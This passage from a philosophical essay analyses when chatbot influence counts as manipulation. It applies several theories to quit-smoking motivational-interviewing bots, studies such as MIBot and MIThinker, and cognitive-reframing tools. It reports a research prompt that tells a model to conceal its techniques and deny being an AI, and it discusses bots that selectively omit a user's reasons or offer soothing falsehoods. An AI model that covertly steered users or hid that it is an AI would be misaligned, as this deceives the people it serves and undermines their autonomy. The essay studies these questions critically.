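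*Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner 2024) argues that Noggle's version misses some manipulation and wrongly counts some other influence as manipulation. In one example of the first problem, a racist school principal speaks to a student with elaborate condescension to frighten her and stop her thinking clearly. The principal believes that fear and unthinking obedience are ideal for someone like her, so on Noggle's version he isn't manipulating her. A more extreme character, Egon, believes that other people's minds are in their ideal state whenever they serve him. He lies to people and plays on their feelings, but on Noggle's version he can never manipulate anyone for his own benefit. The more self-centred people's ideas about what is good for others, the less often they count as manipulators, which seems backwards. A company that sincerely believed its users were better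 off the more they depended on its chatbot would likewise not count as manipulating them when it made them more dependent.

Noggle's version gives even odder results when the mistake runs in the other direction. Egon occasionally gives in to sympathy and treats someone honestly and kindly, while believing that he is leading them away from their ideal condition. On one occasion the principal, out of professional habit, helps the student more than he thinks is good for her. Noggle's version counts both as manipulators when they are behaving decently. Werner regards these cases as the strongest evidence against it.

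Werner also thinks that Noggle's version is little use to people who want to avoid manipulating others. Suppose the developer of the shaming bot reconsiders the design and asks what a user should ideally feel after missing a workout. If the developer imagines being in the user's place but otherwise unchanged, the answer will reflect the developer's own love of discipline, whereas imagining sharing all of the user's values will give an answer that reflects the user's ideals instead. Noggle's version requires people to use their own ideals and also to judge what is ideal for someone else, and Werner finds nothing in it about how to combine the two.

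Another problem is that outsiders can rarely check what ideals an influencer sincerely holds. Noggle later suggested using the influencer's ideals to judge whether they are guilty of acting manipulatively, and objective criteria to decide questions of public policy, such as whether clinicians should use nudges. Werner objects that the word "manipulative" would then mean two unconnected things. For chatbots, that seems acceptable, because a clinic deciding whether to offer an app mainly needs to know what the app does to patients, and can let others decide whether anyone at the company deserves blame.

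Defining manipulation by the correct ideals also raises difficulties. The developer of a grief app and one of its users might both conclude, after careful thought, that nobody should grieve for more than a month. If they are wrong, then on Hanna's version the app manipulates the user by helping her towards a state that both sincerely thought best. Werner finds that hard to accept, and agrees with Noggle that some emotions may have no objective standard. Werner thinks a mixture of the two versions is more promising, though more complicated.

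### When the influencer may have no ideals

Noggle's 1996 definition of manipulation can't be applied to a language model until someone settles the dispute over whether the model has intentions towards its users and beliefs about how frightened they should be. If it has no intentions, nothing it writes can be manipulative under this definition, even a message that scares a user out of cancelling a subscription. If it does have intentions, someone has to find out what they are, and the model's own statements are weak evidence because training shaped those statements too.

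Using the correct ideals solves only half of this problem, because Hanna's definition still requires intention. Barnhill's 2014 wording suits software better, because the definition quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy omits two phrases that the workshop draft included, "intentionally" and the reference to the manipulator's ideals. Researchers could apply the 2014 definition by comparing what users believe and feel, before and after a conversation, with what the facts warrant. But a definition that doesn't require intention also covers accidents. A weather app that wrongly forecasts sunshine gives people a false belief that may well spoil their day, but nobody would say it had manipulated them.

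Another option is to look at the beliefs and intentions of the designers, who certainly have them. This works for the quit-coach, because its prompt records what its developer wanted. But the way a general-purpose chatbot talks to users results from the judgments of many engineers and raters, few of whom had any view about how afraid a particular user should be. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* likewise treats the difficulty of identifying intent in digital influence as a weakness of intention-based theories.

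Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* avoids some of these problems by focusing on how the influencer chooses a method. Manipulators choose one because it gets the result, without caring whether it reveals reasons to the other person. On Klenk's account, influence is manipulative unless it meets two conditions: the method reveals reasons to the other person, and the influencer would have chosen a different method if it had not. Like an argument, a picture or a show of emotion can reveal reasons, provided that it makes people more likely to act on good reasons because they recognise them.

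Klenk uses the familiar example of a cafeteria manager who arranges the food so that pupils choose salad. The manager wants them to eat well and has no wish for them to choose food for bad reasons, so Noggle's definition doesn't fit, but Klenk still thinks the manager manipulates them. Klenk also describes a politician who doesn't care about the environment but wins votes with good arguments for protecting it. The voters end up with well-founded beliefs, but the politician is manipulative because bad arguments would have served him just as well if they had won as many votes.

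Klenk's account can distinguish two chatbots that Noggle's cannot. Suppose one developer chooses a calm tone because calmer people think better, and another chooses the same tone because soothed users renew their subscriptions. If a user's fear is groundless, both developers are moving it towards its ideal, so neither is manipulating the user on Noggle's account, but the developer who wants renewals is on Klenk's.

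Klenk's test may be too strict. Suppose a developer tries twenty versions of a quit-coach and keeps the one that gets the most people to stop smoking. That version works by reminding people of their own good reasons, but the developer would have kept one that worked by flattery if it had scored higher. This breaks Klenk's first condition, and by the same reasoning nearly everyone who chooses health software by its results alone would count as a manipulator. Klenk doesn't hold that manipulation is always wrong, so the charge needn't be serious. The developer could also avoid the charge by testing whether users can explain their decision, as well as whether they quit, and rejecting any version whose users can't.

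It is unclear whether a machine can be careless in the relevant sense. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) recalls having once argued that technology is manipulative because it cannot care about our reasons, but is now unsure whether that incapacity makes technology manipulative or means the concept does not apply to it. The people who decide how to train these systems can be careless, however. If they choose to train a model on users' ratings, the training favours replies that users like, whether or not those replies reveal any reasons. To show carelessness here, an investigator would need evidence about what the developers tested for, but not a theory of machine minds. For general-purpose chatbots, looking for carelessness in the developers seems the most workable of the options.

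Klenk also argues that people can be manipulated without a manipulator. On this proposal, behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. If Iago had been a robot without intentions, Othello would have had the same complaint. That is plausible about Othello, but Klenk also applies the idea to low underpasses that keep some of a city's people from reaching a public beach. The builders wronged the people they shut out, but it is odd to call those people manipulated.

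### Where a belief ends up and how it got there

In another of Klenk's variations on the play, Desdemona really has been unfaithful. Othello's belief is then true, but he can still complain about the way Iago led him to it. Noggle's ideals of truth and fit concern the state of mind that an influence leaves a person in, while Klenk's question about reasons concerns how the influence brought them there.

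A calm tone is sometimes a good reason to feel reassured. Passengers in turbulence are right to listen to how the cabin crew sound, because the crew would sound different if something were badly wrong. A chatbot prompted to stay calm might sound much the same during a gas leak in the kitchen, so its tone is little evidence that anyone is safe. This didn't matter to the woman with the hob, who already knew it was off. But someone who wasn't sure, and was reassured by the chatbot's tone, would have reached the right feeling in a bad way. As Werner notes, Noggle's more recent work allows for ideals about the mental process behind an emotion, so the ideal-deviation account can consider how a feeling was produced. Its defenders would then have to say which processes are proper, and that may be no easier than saying when an influence bypasses reason.

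The difference is clearest with confidence, which researchers have measured changing in smokers after conversations with a chatbot. In an example with invented figures, a smoker has a 10% chance of quitting if she makes a serious attempt, but she believes her chance is 2%. A coaching bot warmly tells her that she can do it, without giving any evidence, and her estimate rises to either 8% or 40%.

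If her confidence rises to 8%, her error shrinks from eight percentage points to two. The bot used only cheerful encouragement, but it moved her closer to the truth, so this is no more manipulative than calming the fear about the hob. That assumes the developer wanted her confidence to be realistic. If the prompt told the bot to raise her confidence as high as possible, and it only reached 8%, then the developer was trying to push her past the truth. That is a manipulative action under Noggle's 1996 definition, which requires only an attempt, but it isn't manipulation under Barnhill's, because the attempt failed.

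If her estimate rises to 40%, it is thirty points above the true figure of 10%. She is also much more likely to try. Suppose her probability of trying was 20% when her estimate was 2%, and is 80% now. Her overall chance of quitting has risen from 2% to 8%, so the encouragement has done her a lot of good. It has not made her belief more accurate, because the belief is about her chance of quitting if she tries, which is still 10%.

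A bot that deliberately did this would be doing something very like telling a kind lie, and on the simplest reading of the account, it would have manipulated her. For Noggle, desires need only match what a person believes there is reason to do. Her reluctance to try may already have matched her gloomy estimate, so the developer can't reply that the false belief at least repaired her desires.

The developer has better defences. On Noggle's version, the developer may sincerely think that optimism is the ideal state for someone giving up cigarettes. On Barnhill's version, overestimating one's chances may fall short of the ideal in a way that typically serves people's interests. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer could be no if smokers who expected to quit easily and failed were slower to try again.

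The encouragement may also have raised the smoker's hope without raising her estimate of her chances. A researcher could check by asking her for a number. If she still says 2% but feels more hopeful, truth is not obviously the right standard for judging what the bot changed. Barnhill describes an argument among friends about Barack Obama's "Yes We Can" speeches, in which some agreed that the speeches gave people unwarranted hope but saw nothing wrong with that.

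Confidence can also raise the chance of success, because a smoker who expects to quit may hold out longer against a craving. If each extra ten points of confidence adds two points to her real chance, the invented figures change as follows.

| Her estimate | Error if her chance stays at 10% | Her chance if confidence helps | Error if confidence helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 points too low | 10% | 8 points too low |
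| 8% | 2 points too low | 11.2% | 3.2 points too low |
| 12% | 2 points too high | 12% | none |
| 40% | 30 points too high | 17.6% | 22.4 points too high |

If she believes her chance of quitting is 12%, it is 12%. If she believes it is 40%, her chance is better than at any of the lower estimates, but her belief is much further from the truth than when she started. For the 40% estimate to be accurate, each extra point of confidence would have to add nearly 0.8 of a point to her chance, about four times as much as this example assumes. So a developer would have to show that confidence raises people's chance of quitting by about as much as the bot inflates their confidence, not just that it helps.

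Confidence could matter even more than that. Suppose instead that a smoker who expects a 2% chance of quitting stops trying at the first craving and really does have a 2% chance, while one who expects a 40% chance holds out and really has 40%. Each belief is true for the person who holds it, so truth gives no reason to prefer either. A bot that raised a smoker's expectation from 2% to 40% would therefore not be moving her away from the ideal for belief, and she would be far better off.

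In the example with the table, the bot could also do better by telling her how confidence works. If she learned that people who expect to succeed hold out longer, and by how much, she could work out for herself that 12% was the right figure, but no honest explanation of the same facts would lead her to 40%.

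## Motivational interviewing by chatbot

A chatbot that helps people quit smoking is using motivational interviewing much as its inventors intended when it dwells on a smoker's cough and passes over the quiet ten minutes he gets from a cigarette. The American psychologist William Miller first described the method in 1983, for use with problem drinkers, and later developed it with Stephen Rollnick. Forsberg, Forsberg and Miller count more than 2,000 published controlled trials in *What's wrong with motivational interviewing?* The method suits chatbots because it consists entirely of talk, and because researchers already had detailed scales for scoring how well a counsellor does it.

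### How a counsellor draws out change talk

Many smokers and drinkers are ambivalent, wanting both to stop and to carry on. If a counsellor argues for stopping, they tend to reply with the arguments for carrying on. Miller's idea was to have the client argue for the change instead. Anything a client says in favour of changing the target behaviour is called change talk ("I can't get up the stairs any more"), and anything in favour of keeping it is called sustain talk ("It's the only thing that calms me down").

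Black and Forsberg (2020), in *Ethical challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care*, list the four core skills as open questions, affirmations, reflections and summaries. An open question invites a long answer, as in "What bothers you about smoking?" An affirmation credits the client for a strength or an effort, such as lasting three weeks without a cigarette last spring. A reflection rephrases what the client said. Simple reflections stay close to the original, while complex ones add some meaning, so a counselor might respond to "I get out of breath" with "You're worried about where this is heading." A summary restates several of the client's remarks together.

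These skills don't favour change by themselves, since a counsellor could also use them to ask what someone enjoys about smoking and reflect the answer. The counsellor steers the client by choosing which statements to explore. When a client says something in favour of stopping, the counsellor asks for an example, reflects it and repeats it in the summary, but when the client defends smoking, the counsellor acknowledges this and returns to the reasons for stopping. In *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not*, Miller and Rollnick (2009) openly describe the method as "selectively eliciting and reinforcing" the client's own arguments for change.

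Miller and Rollnick contrast motivational interviewing with the decisional balance, an older exercise in which counsellor and client explore the pros and cons equally, often in a four-box table. They have used the exercise themselves when they wanted to avoid influencing a client's choice. But they think that using it routinely can work against the aims of motivational interviewing, because it elicits arguments against change (sustain talk). In their view, an ambivalent person already knows both sides and is stuck because the two cancel out, so they think that person needs a one-sided method.

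Miller and Rose's *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* connects the method with two older psychological theories that could explain why it matters who voices the argument. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people feel uncomfortable when their words and actions conflict, so someone who has just argued for stopping has a new motive to stop. According to self-perception theory, people work out their own attitudes partly by noticing what they say and do.

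The second theory raises a problem for the method. A smoker who hears herself give several reasons for quitting may conclude that she strongly wants to quit. But how much she says in favour of quitting depends partly on what the counsellor asks, so her words are weaker evidence of her wishes than she is likely to think. She could form a false belief about herself without being told anything false.

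Counsellors do influence what clients say in this way. Miller and Rose describe a 1993 experiment in which the same counsellors gave problem drinkers feedback in one of two styles, chosen at random. They either tried to persuade the drinkers and confronted their resistance, or listened, reflected and drew out the drinkers' own concerns. Drinkers in the second group produced about twice as much change talk and half as much resistance.

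### What earns a high score

Researchers commonly score counsellors with the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code. It has four overall scales, each running from 1 to 5, which cover partnership, empathy, "cultivating change talk" and "softening sustain talk".

*MIThinker* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) prints the wording of all four scales. A counsellor gets a 5 for softening sustain talk by making "a marked and consistent effort to decrease the depth, strength, or momentum" of what the client says in favour of keeping things as they are. A counsellor who shows no particular attention to change talk, or preference for it, gets the lowest mark for cultivating it. A warm, fair and perceptive counsellor who gave both sides equal time could still score poorly on these two scales. Neither scale takes marks off for steering the client too much.

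Researchers now use these scales to evaluate language models. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, all released by 2025, on 96 scripted conversations. They then tested the best three on transcripts of 34 real sessions at a hospital in Bengaluru. At each turn, a model read the conversation so far and wrote the therapist's next line. On the real sessions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first 26 times, and the psychiatrist who had conducted them ranked first 7 times.

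Jha and colleagues warn that the scoring may exaggerate the gap. It gives a psychiatrist no credit for a well-timed "yeah" but credits a model for every elaborate reflection. The patients' lines were also fixed in advance, so the benchmark measures technique and cannot show whether any patient would have responded well to it.

In their prompt to the models, Jha and colleagues listed more change talk and less sustain talk among the signs of a successful conversation, along with empathy and equality between client and therapist. They also told the models to selectively highlight change talk in their summaries, but to "be sure to not sound insincere by ignoring sustain talk". This gives the models a reason to mention sustain talk that doesn't depend on whether the client's reasons against changing matter.

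Yang and colleagues built a system with two models. The smaller one, MIThinker, writes a private assessment of the client's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions and trust, and chooses a technique. The larger one then uses the assessment to write the reply. They count a session as a success if the system evokes motivation to change. By that measure, a session would fail if the client thought hard and concluded, for good reasons, that now was the wrong time to change.

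Their prompt also instructs the larger model not to mention motivational interviewing or any of its techniques to the client. The model must also not let the client know that it is an AI, because the truth "will break their heart". The clients in these tests were language models playing a part, so the instructions misled nobody. But a company that copied them into a public product would be hiding both the method and the fact that the speaker is an AI. The influence would then be covert in Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's sense.

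### Five reasons on each side

Suppose a woman tells a quit-smoking coach that she has five reasons to stop. She coughs every morning, cigarettes cost her a lot, her son complains about the smell, her father died of emphysema, and she hates standing outside in the rain. She also has five reasons to continue. Smoking calms her, she enjoys it, she has her best conversations on cigarette breaks, she put on weight the last time she stopped, and she was so irritable that week that she frightened her son.

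The bot reflects all five of her reasons to stop smoking and one of her five reasons to carry on, that smoking calms her. Its summary repeats the same six. The reasons to stop have now been mentioned fifteen times, five by her and ten by the bot. The reasons to carry on have been mentioned seven times, five by her and two by the bot. The split was even at first and is now 68% to 32%, and it will tilt further if the bot next asks about her father.

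Everything the bot told her is true. One could object that giving a summary normally implies that it covers what matters, so leaving out her son's fright implies that it wasn't important. If the bot had introduced the summary as everything she had said, it would have said something false. But if it only offered to go over "some of what you've told me", there is no false claim or implication to correct.

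In practice, complex reflections add meaning that the client may not have intended. In one of the Bengaluru sessions, a man who had watched his father drink in the mornings agreed that he hadn't wanted to do the same, and added that he never smoked or drank until he graduated and was more into sports. The psychiatrist answered "Okay." Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that he had made "a very conscious choice" to go in a completely different direction from his father. That may be true, but it goes further than what he said. At least 96% of the best models' reflections on these transcripts were complex, compared with 39% of the psychiatrist's, so the models had many more chances to add meaning that clients didn't intend.

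As with the man with the cough, the bot's influence does not count as bypassing on Cave's narrow definition, but it does on the broadest reading. It probably does on the hidden-influence reading too, because the reflections arrive one at a time, each in answer to something she has just written, so she would have to go back and count to notice the pattern.

On the ideal-deviation account, it matters whether her attention ended up further from what is relevant to her choice. An even split is not necessarily ideal, because her father's emphysema deserves more thought than her dislike of rain, even though each counts as one reason. Given the harms of smoking, 68% may well be closer to the ideal than 50%.

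She may not have started from an even split either. Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers*, note that ambivalent smokers keep smoking partly because they spend little time thinking about it. Craving could make this worse by drawing attention to how good a cigarette would be. Suppose that by her own values the reasons to stop deserve 70% of her attention, and that craving has cut this to 40%. A bot that raises it to 68% has almost restored the proper share, so its influence is acceptable on this account for the same reason as the calm tone. If she had started the conversation at 70%, a push of the same size would have taken her well above that share.

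So the same bot could manipulate one user and help the next. A developer who wanted only to help would have to find out whether each user's view was lopsided to begin with. Neither Jha and colleagues' prompt nor Yang and colleagues' includes a step for that, although the models do look for change talk and sustain talk.

A correction for craving should also leave out the reasons that craving distorts, but the bot did nearly the opposite. The one reason to carry on smoking that it kept was that a cigarette would calm her, which craving might well exaggerate. It dropped her memory of frightening her son, which has little to do with craving and which she needs to think about before she tries again. One could test how much craving affected the way she weighed her reasons by asking her to rate all ten shortly after a cigarette, when the craving should be weak, and again some hours later. If the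 ratings barely changed, the bot had no such distortion to correct.

A defender can still say that the omission is only temporary. Motivational interviewing ends with planning, when a competent counsellor would return to her weight and her temper as problems to solve. That seems a good answer to the worry that she will be unprepared, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about her decision, because she will already have made it by then. However, a decision to stop smoking is easy to reverse, since she can light a cigarette the next morning, whereas the same technique would be much harder to defend before an operation.

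### Can the method create a motive?

Practitioners have argued since the 1990s about whether motivational interviewing is manipulative. Miller (1994), in *Motivational Interviewing*, observed that people who call the method "manipulative" are both describing and judging it. Miller wrote that, as a description, the word could mean that the method is effective at changing behaviour, that it does so in people who haven't asked to change, or that it may work through processes that aren't immediately apparent.

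The first meaning is unobjectionable, since a doctor's clear explanation also changes behaviour. The third is close to the hidden-influence reading of "bypass". An example from Yang and colleagues illustrates the second. A man whose workplace has gone smoke-free asks for help getting through the day, but makes clear that he won't quit. A language model, prompted to reconstruct the counsellor's reasoning, generates a plan to ask about his readiness to quit in order to "build momentum for potential change". He hadn't asked for help quitting, whereas the smoker who signed up with a quit-coach had at least asked for something similar.

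Withers (1995), in *Motivational Interviewing*, questioned whether any of this was unique to Miller's method, and suggested judging a therapy's goals separately from its means. The first point has some merit. Carl Rogers, the founder of client-centred therapy, rejected rewarding some kinds of client speech over others, yet Miller and Rollnick cite findings by his student Charles Truax which suggest that Rogers did so in sessions. If even Rogers did this, most therapists probably do too, and motivational interviewing differs mainly in doing it deliberately and keeping track of it.

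Miller (1995), in *The ethics of motivational interviewing revisited*, replied that it is difficult to judge a method apart from its goals and setting. Whether he is right depends on the account of manipulation. Someone who holds the bypass account can judge the means alone, and must reach the same verdict whether the bot favours quitting or smoking. Miller is right on the ideal-deviation account, because nobody can tell whether selective questions distort a person's view without knowing the choice and how the person saw it before.

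Miller and Rollnick later offered a more ambitious defence. They argue that the method is not a trick, because it draws out arguments that clients already have and "cannot manufacture" motivation to change in someone who truly has none. In the same passage, they call it unethical to use the method to sell products, fill private treatment beds or obtain consent to research. These claims fit together awkwardly, because if the method could only help people act on their own motives, it is hard to see what would be so bad about using it to sell cars to people who partly want one. Black and Forsberg notice the same tension and point out that the first claim could be read as permitting any target behaviour.

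Black and Forsberg also doubt that the first claim is true. A counsellor reinforces whatever change talk comes up, including remarks that have little to do with the client's deeper values. If the bot keeps returning to the woman's dislike of rain, for example, she may give it more weight than she would think sensible on reflection, and too little to better reasons on the other side. They conclude that practitioners should accept the risk that the method is manipulative and discuss openly when the benefits justify it. They think the benefits do justify using it to help people keep up HIV medication, at least in general, but they insist on comparing it with the alternatives, including doing nothing.

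It would hardly matter if Miller and Rollnick were right that the method never creates a motive from nothing, because ambivalent people already have motives on both sides and a counsellor only needs to choose between them. A tobacco company's chatbot could use the same four skills to draw out the woman's reasons for smoking, without creating any of them. It could ask about the conversations on her breaks, reflect back how miserable her last attempt to quit was, and credit her for knowing her own mind.

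If either bot could have persuaded her that afternoon, her reasons alone don't explain her decision, because they were the same in both conversations. This is probably the best argument that the influence is nonrational even when every reason comes from the client. Testing this on smokers would be unethical, but a researcher could test it on a harmless choice, such as whether to take up swimming or running.

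### What happened to 106 smokers

Ali and colleagues, a team of engineers and clinicians in Toronto, built a quit-smoking chatbot called MIBot. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o with a single long prompt, which the clinicians revised after reading practice conversations. They had the chatbot use shorter replies and simpler words, build some rapport before bringing up smoking, and delay planning until the client used less sustain talk. A second copy of the model checked each reply for anything harmful, including a suggestion to smoke.

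The team recruited 106 people online who smoked at least five cigarettes a day, most of whom had little confidence that they could quit. Each talked with MIBot once, typically for about 19 minutes. Before the conversation, just after it and a week later, they rated from 0 to 10 how important quitting was to them, how confident they were of succeeding, and how ready they were to start.

| Average rating (0–10) | Before | Just after | One week later |
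|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Confidence | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Readiness | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

After a week, confidence had risen by 1.7 points and importance by about half a point. The change in readiness was too small to distinguish from chance. About 60% of the smokers became more confident, 28% did not change, and the rest became less confident.

The study had no control group, so nobody can say how much of this MIBot caused. The team had picked people with low confidence, and some of them had probably given an unusually low rating that day. Their ratings would have risen a little even without the chatbot. The participants were also paid, as Ali and colleagues acknowledge, and may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

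The largest change was in the smokers' belief that they would succeed, which is a belief that can be true or false. In theory, drawing out someone's reasons to quit should make quitting seem more important, so this isn't quite the expected pattern. Ali and colleagues chose confidence as their main measure because earlier studies found that it predicts quitting. But a smoker's confidence ordinarily reflects things like how the last attempt went, and confidence that comes from a pleasant conversation may be a much weaker predictor. Without figures on how many of the 106 went on to quit, it is impossible to tell whether MIBot made their view of their chances more accurate or just more optimistic.

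In the MIBot transcripts, 59% of the smokers' remarks for or against changing were change talk, so about two in five still favoured smoking. The share of change talk was 53% in a set of good demonstrations by human counsellors and 23% in poor ones. Ali and colleagues have released the transcripts with each remark labelled, so anyone could count how often MIBot reflected a reason to smoke compared with a reason to quit. That count would show how closely a working chatbot resembles the one that reflected five reasons on one side and one on the other.

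### Whether the steering is needed

Miller and Rose divide motivational interviewing into a relational part, which is empathy and respect for the client, and a technical part, which is selectively drawing out change talk (the client's own statements in favor of change). If manipulation is pro tanto wrong and the technical part is manipulative, a developer should leave that part out whenever the relational part works as well alone.

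The evidence for the relational part is impressive. In Miller and colleagues' 1980 study of behaviour therapy, supervisors ranked nine counsellors by how much empathy they showed. The ranking accounted for two thirds of the variation in how much clients were drinking six months later, and a quarter of it after two years. The study had few counsellors, and clients who were doing well may have been easier to empathise with, but few things in this field predict drinking so strongly.

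The evidence for the technical part is more mixed. Miller and Rose report two sets of recordings in which the amount of change talk did not predict what clients did afterwards. In one set, clients who resisted more during the session drank more afterwards. The linguist Paul Amrhein then reanalysed the other set by rating how strongly clients expressed themselves. The strength of the desire or reasons to change that clients expressed did not directly predict drug use, but commitment that strengthened over the session predicted abstinence during the following year. This doesn't show that drawing out such talk causes people to change, since those who are going to stop may sound more committed beforehand.

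Steering too hard can also backfire. Miller and Rollnick report that in the trial Amrhein studied, the manual required therapists to end every session with a plan for change, whether or not the client was ready. About two thirds of the clients grew more committed during the session and stopped using drugs almost completely for the following year. Among the rest, commitment fell back to zero when planning began, and they went on using drugs often, though half as often as before. However, a trial with such a clumsy manual does not test the method fairly, and the clients who resisted planning may already have been less ready to stop.

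A direct test has to compare the full method with a version that keeps the empathy and leaves out the steering. The 1993 experiment with problem drinkers did not do this, because the counsellors were trying to bring about change in both styles. Most chatbot trials have not done it either. *New Doc on the Block* (Karve, Calpey and colleagues, 2025) reviews 15 studies of AI systems that deliver motivational interviewing, of which only three were randomised trials. Two of those compared a motivational chatbot with a confrontational one. Both chatbots push towards change, so these trials can show which way of pushing works better but not whether pushing helps. The third compared a motivational chatbot for smokers with a neutral one, which is closer to a direct test.

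Other controlled results are encouraging for chatbots but don't resolve questions about steering. *Data Augmentation Supporting a Conversational Agent Designed for Smoking Cessation Support Groups* (2025) cites a pilot trial of QuitBot. Among participants who completed the program, 63% had not smoked for 30 days, compared with 38.5% in a group that used a text-message service. People tend to finish a program when it is working for them, so the 63% figure probably overstates QuitBot's success. Its advantage also may not have come from motivational interviewing.

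In *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?*, Bak, Quan and colleagues (2025) studied people who were ambivalent about eating better. Their chatbot, CounselLLM, uses motivational interviewing and is prompted to encourage users to think about the harm that unhealthy habits might do. After talking with it, people had stronger intentions to change their diet immediately, although their knowledge and perceptions had not changed. This is roughly what one would expect if the conversation shifted people's attention among things they already knew. It would also fit the simpler explanation that a supportive chat leaves people feeling willing to try.

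These explanations should be easier to separate with chatbots than with human counsellors. A counsellor who has spent years learning to respond selectively to change talk can't easily stop, but a developer can delete the instruction to do so and keep the rest of the prompt. Researchers could randomly assign smokers to the two versions, find out six months later who had quit, and ask everyone to list the reasons for and against quitting. They would also need to check the transcripts to confirm that the neutral version was neutral. Bak and colleagues cite work showing that language models often rush undecided people towards action without being told to.

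## Reframing a painful thought

Motivational interviewing affects which of their own reasons people dwell on. A support chatbot more often works on a single painful thought by reframing it, which means offering another way to see the same facts. Cognitive restructuring, a central part of cognitive behavioural therapy, is a structured form of reframing in which people learn to check exaggerated thoughts.

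### How a chatbot does it

*Facilitating Self-Guided Mental Health Interventions Through Human-Language Model Interaction* (Sharma, Rushton and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for restructuring negative thoughts on the website of Mental Health America, which offers mental health resources to millions of people. Suppose the student who typed "I ruin everything" had taken six exams and failed one. The tool would ask her to write down the thought, the situation behind it, and what emotion she felt and how strongly, perhaps shame at 9 out of 10.

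Next, a language model would rank the "thinking traps" (common biased patterns of thinking) in her thought. Hers is probably overgeneralizing (jumping to a conclusion from one experience). Other traps include catastrophizing (assuming the worst) and fortune telling (trying to predict the future). She would pick the trap she recognised. The model would then suggest three alternative thoughts, based on examples by mental health practitioners, and she could choose one, edit it or write her own. She could also ask for suggestions that were more practical, more supportive or closer to her situation.

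A chatbot can also ask for evidence for and against the thought. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné built one called overit for *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026). It runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and receives different instructions in each of four phases. It first asks what happened, then looks for a belief such as "I'm not good enough" and questions it, then asks "what if" questions that suggest other explanations, and finally helps the user put into words what has changed. They used separate phases partly because a model told to both comfort and challenge people tends only to comfort them.

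### Three replies to the student

Consider three things a chatbot could write back to the student.

| Reply | Bypass account | Ideal-deviation account |
|---|---|---|
| "You passed five of six." | No bypass | Not manipulation |
| "A failure shows you what to study." | A bypass on the broadest reading only | Depends on her situation |
| "This exam doesn't matter." | No bypass, except perhaps on the hidden-influence reading | Manipulation, if deliberate |

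"You passed five of six" is a good reason to stop believing that she ruins everything. She already knew it, but shame had kept her from thinking of it. The reminder makes her belief more accurate and probably brings her shame closer to what one failed paper warrants. The reply could still mislead her in unusual circumstances, such as if she cannot graduate without the sixth paper and the reply leaves her thinking that she nearly has her degree.

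"This exam doesn't matter" is false, because she has to resit it, but it might still improve how she feels. Suppose one failed paper warrants distress of 3 out of 10, and the reply lowers hers from 9 to 1. Her distress was six points too high and is now two points too low, so it is closer to its ideal. But her belief about the exam is now further from the truth, and on the ideal-deviation account that is enough to make the reply manipulative. Barnhill, whose definition of manipulation excludes lying, would disagree.

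The bypass account has trouble counting this reply as manipulation. She can still weigh a false reason, so the reply does not bypass her reasoning even on the broadest reading. The hidden-influence reading might cover it, because she cannot easily tell that the chatbot would have written the same thing about an exam that mattered a great deal. A defender of the account could also say that lying is wrong for separate reasons, which a theory of manipulation need not explain.

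"A failure shows you what to study" is the hardest to judge. It is true, but it does not contradict "I ruin everything", since someone who ruined everything could still learn from failing. It mainly shifts her attention from what the result implies about her to what she should do next. This influence is partly nonrational, although the statement also gives her a reason to study.

But other framings fit the same facts equally well. Her job may leave her too little time to study, in which case she should cut her hours. Her way of revising may not work, and she should ask a tutor for help. Or the subject may not suit her, and she should drop it. All of these could be true at once, but each calls for a different action. A reply that sends her straight to the textbook is what she needs if she skipped a chapter, but it draws her attention away from the most urgent matter if the deadline for dropping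 the subject is tomorrow.

A chatbot told only that she failed a paper cannot identify the relevant framing, and chatbots seem to be weak at fitting the technique to the person. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) reports research in which chatbots showed remarkable empathy but struggled to adapt cognitive behavioural techniques to individual users. In *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Moylan, 2025), eight mental health professionals tried the chatbots Wysa and Replika and also found the care generic.

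Offering several reframes, as the Mental Health America tool does, helps only if they differ in ways that matter. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a student whose research project has failed and who thinks "I'll never complete my PhD". The model's three suggestions are all based on the student carrying on, and none mentions that leaving might be sensible. One also includes "I'm sure I will do better next time", a confident prediction that looks like fortune telling, one of the tool's own thinking traps.

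### Useful thoughts and true ones

One could object that therapy aims at useful thoughts, whether or not they are true. *Cognitive Reframing of Negative Thoughts through Human-Language Model Interaction* (Sharma, Rushton and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study on the same website, takes three marks of a successful reframe from the psychotherapy literature: the person can relate to it, it helps, and it is easy to remember. These criteria do not include truth. If false thoughts are sometimes the most useful, good therapy will sometimes move people away from the truth, which counts as manipulation under the ideal-deviation account.

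Two bodies of psychological research seem to support this objection. In *Illusion and Well-Being* (1988), Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that most people think too well of themselves, overestimate their control over events and are too optimistic about their future. They called these errors positive illusions and argued that these illusions help people be happy and productive.

The other idea, depressive realism, is that depressed people see some things more accurately than others do. It comes largely from experiments that Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published in 1979. Students chose whether to press a button, watched whether a green light came on, and estimated how much control they had over the light. When the light came on often but the button made no difference, students who were not depressed thought they had some control, while depressed students came closer to the truth.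 If that holds generally, a chatbot that cheers up a depressed user may be giving her the same illusions that other people have.

Later evidence for depressive realism is weak. Michael Moore and David Fresco combined 75 studies in 2012 and found only a very small difference between depressed and non-depressed people, who both erred on the positive side. In 2022 Amelia Dev and colleagues repeated the button experiment with two new groups and did not find the original pattern.

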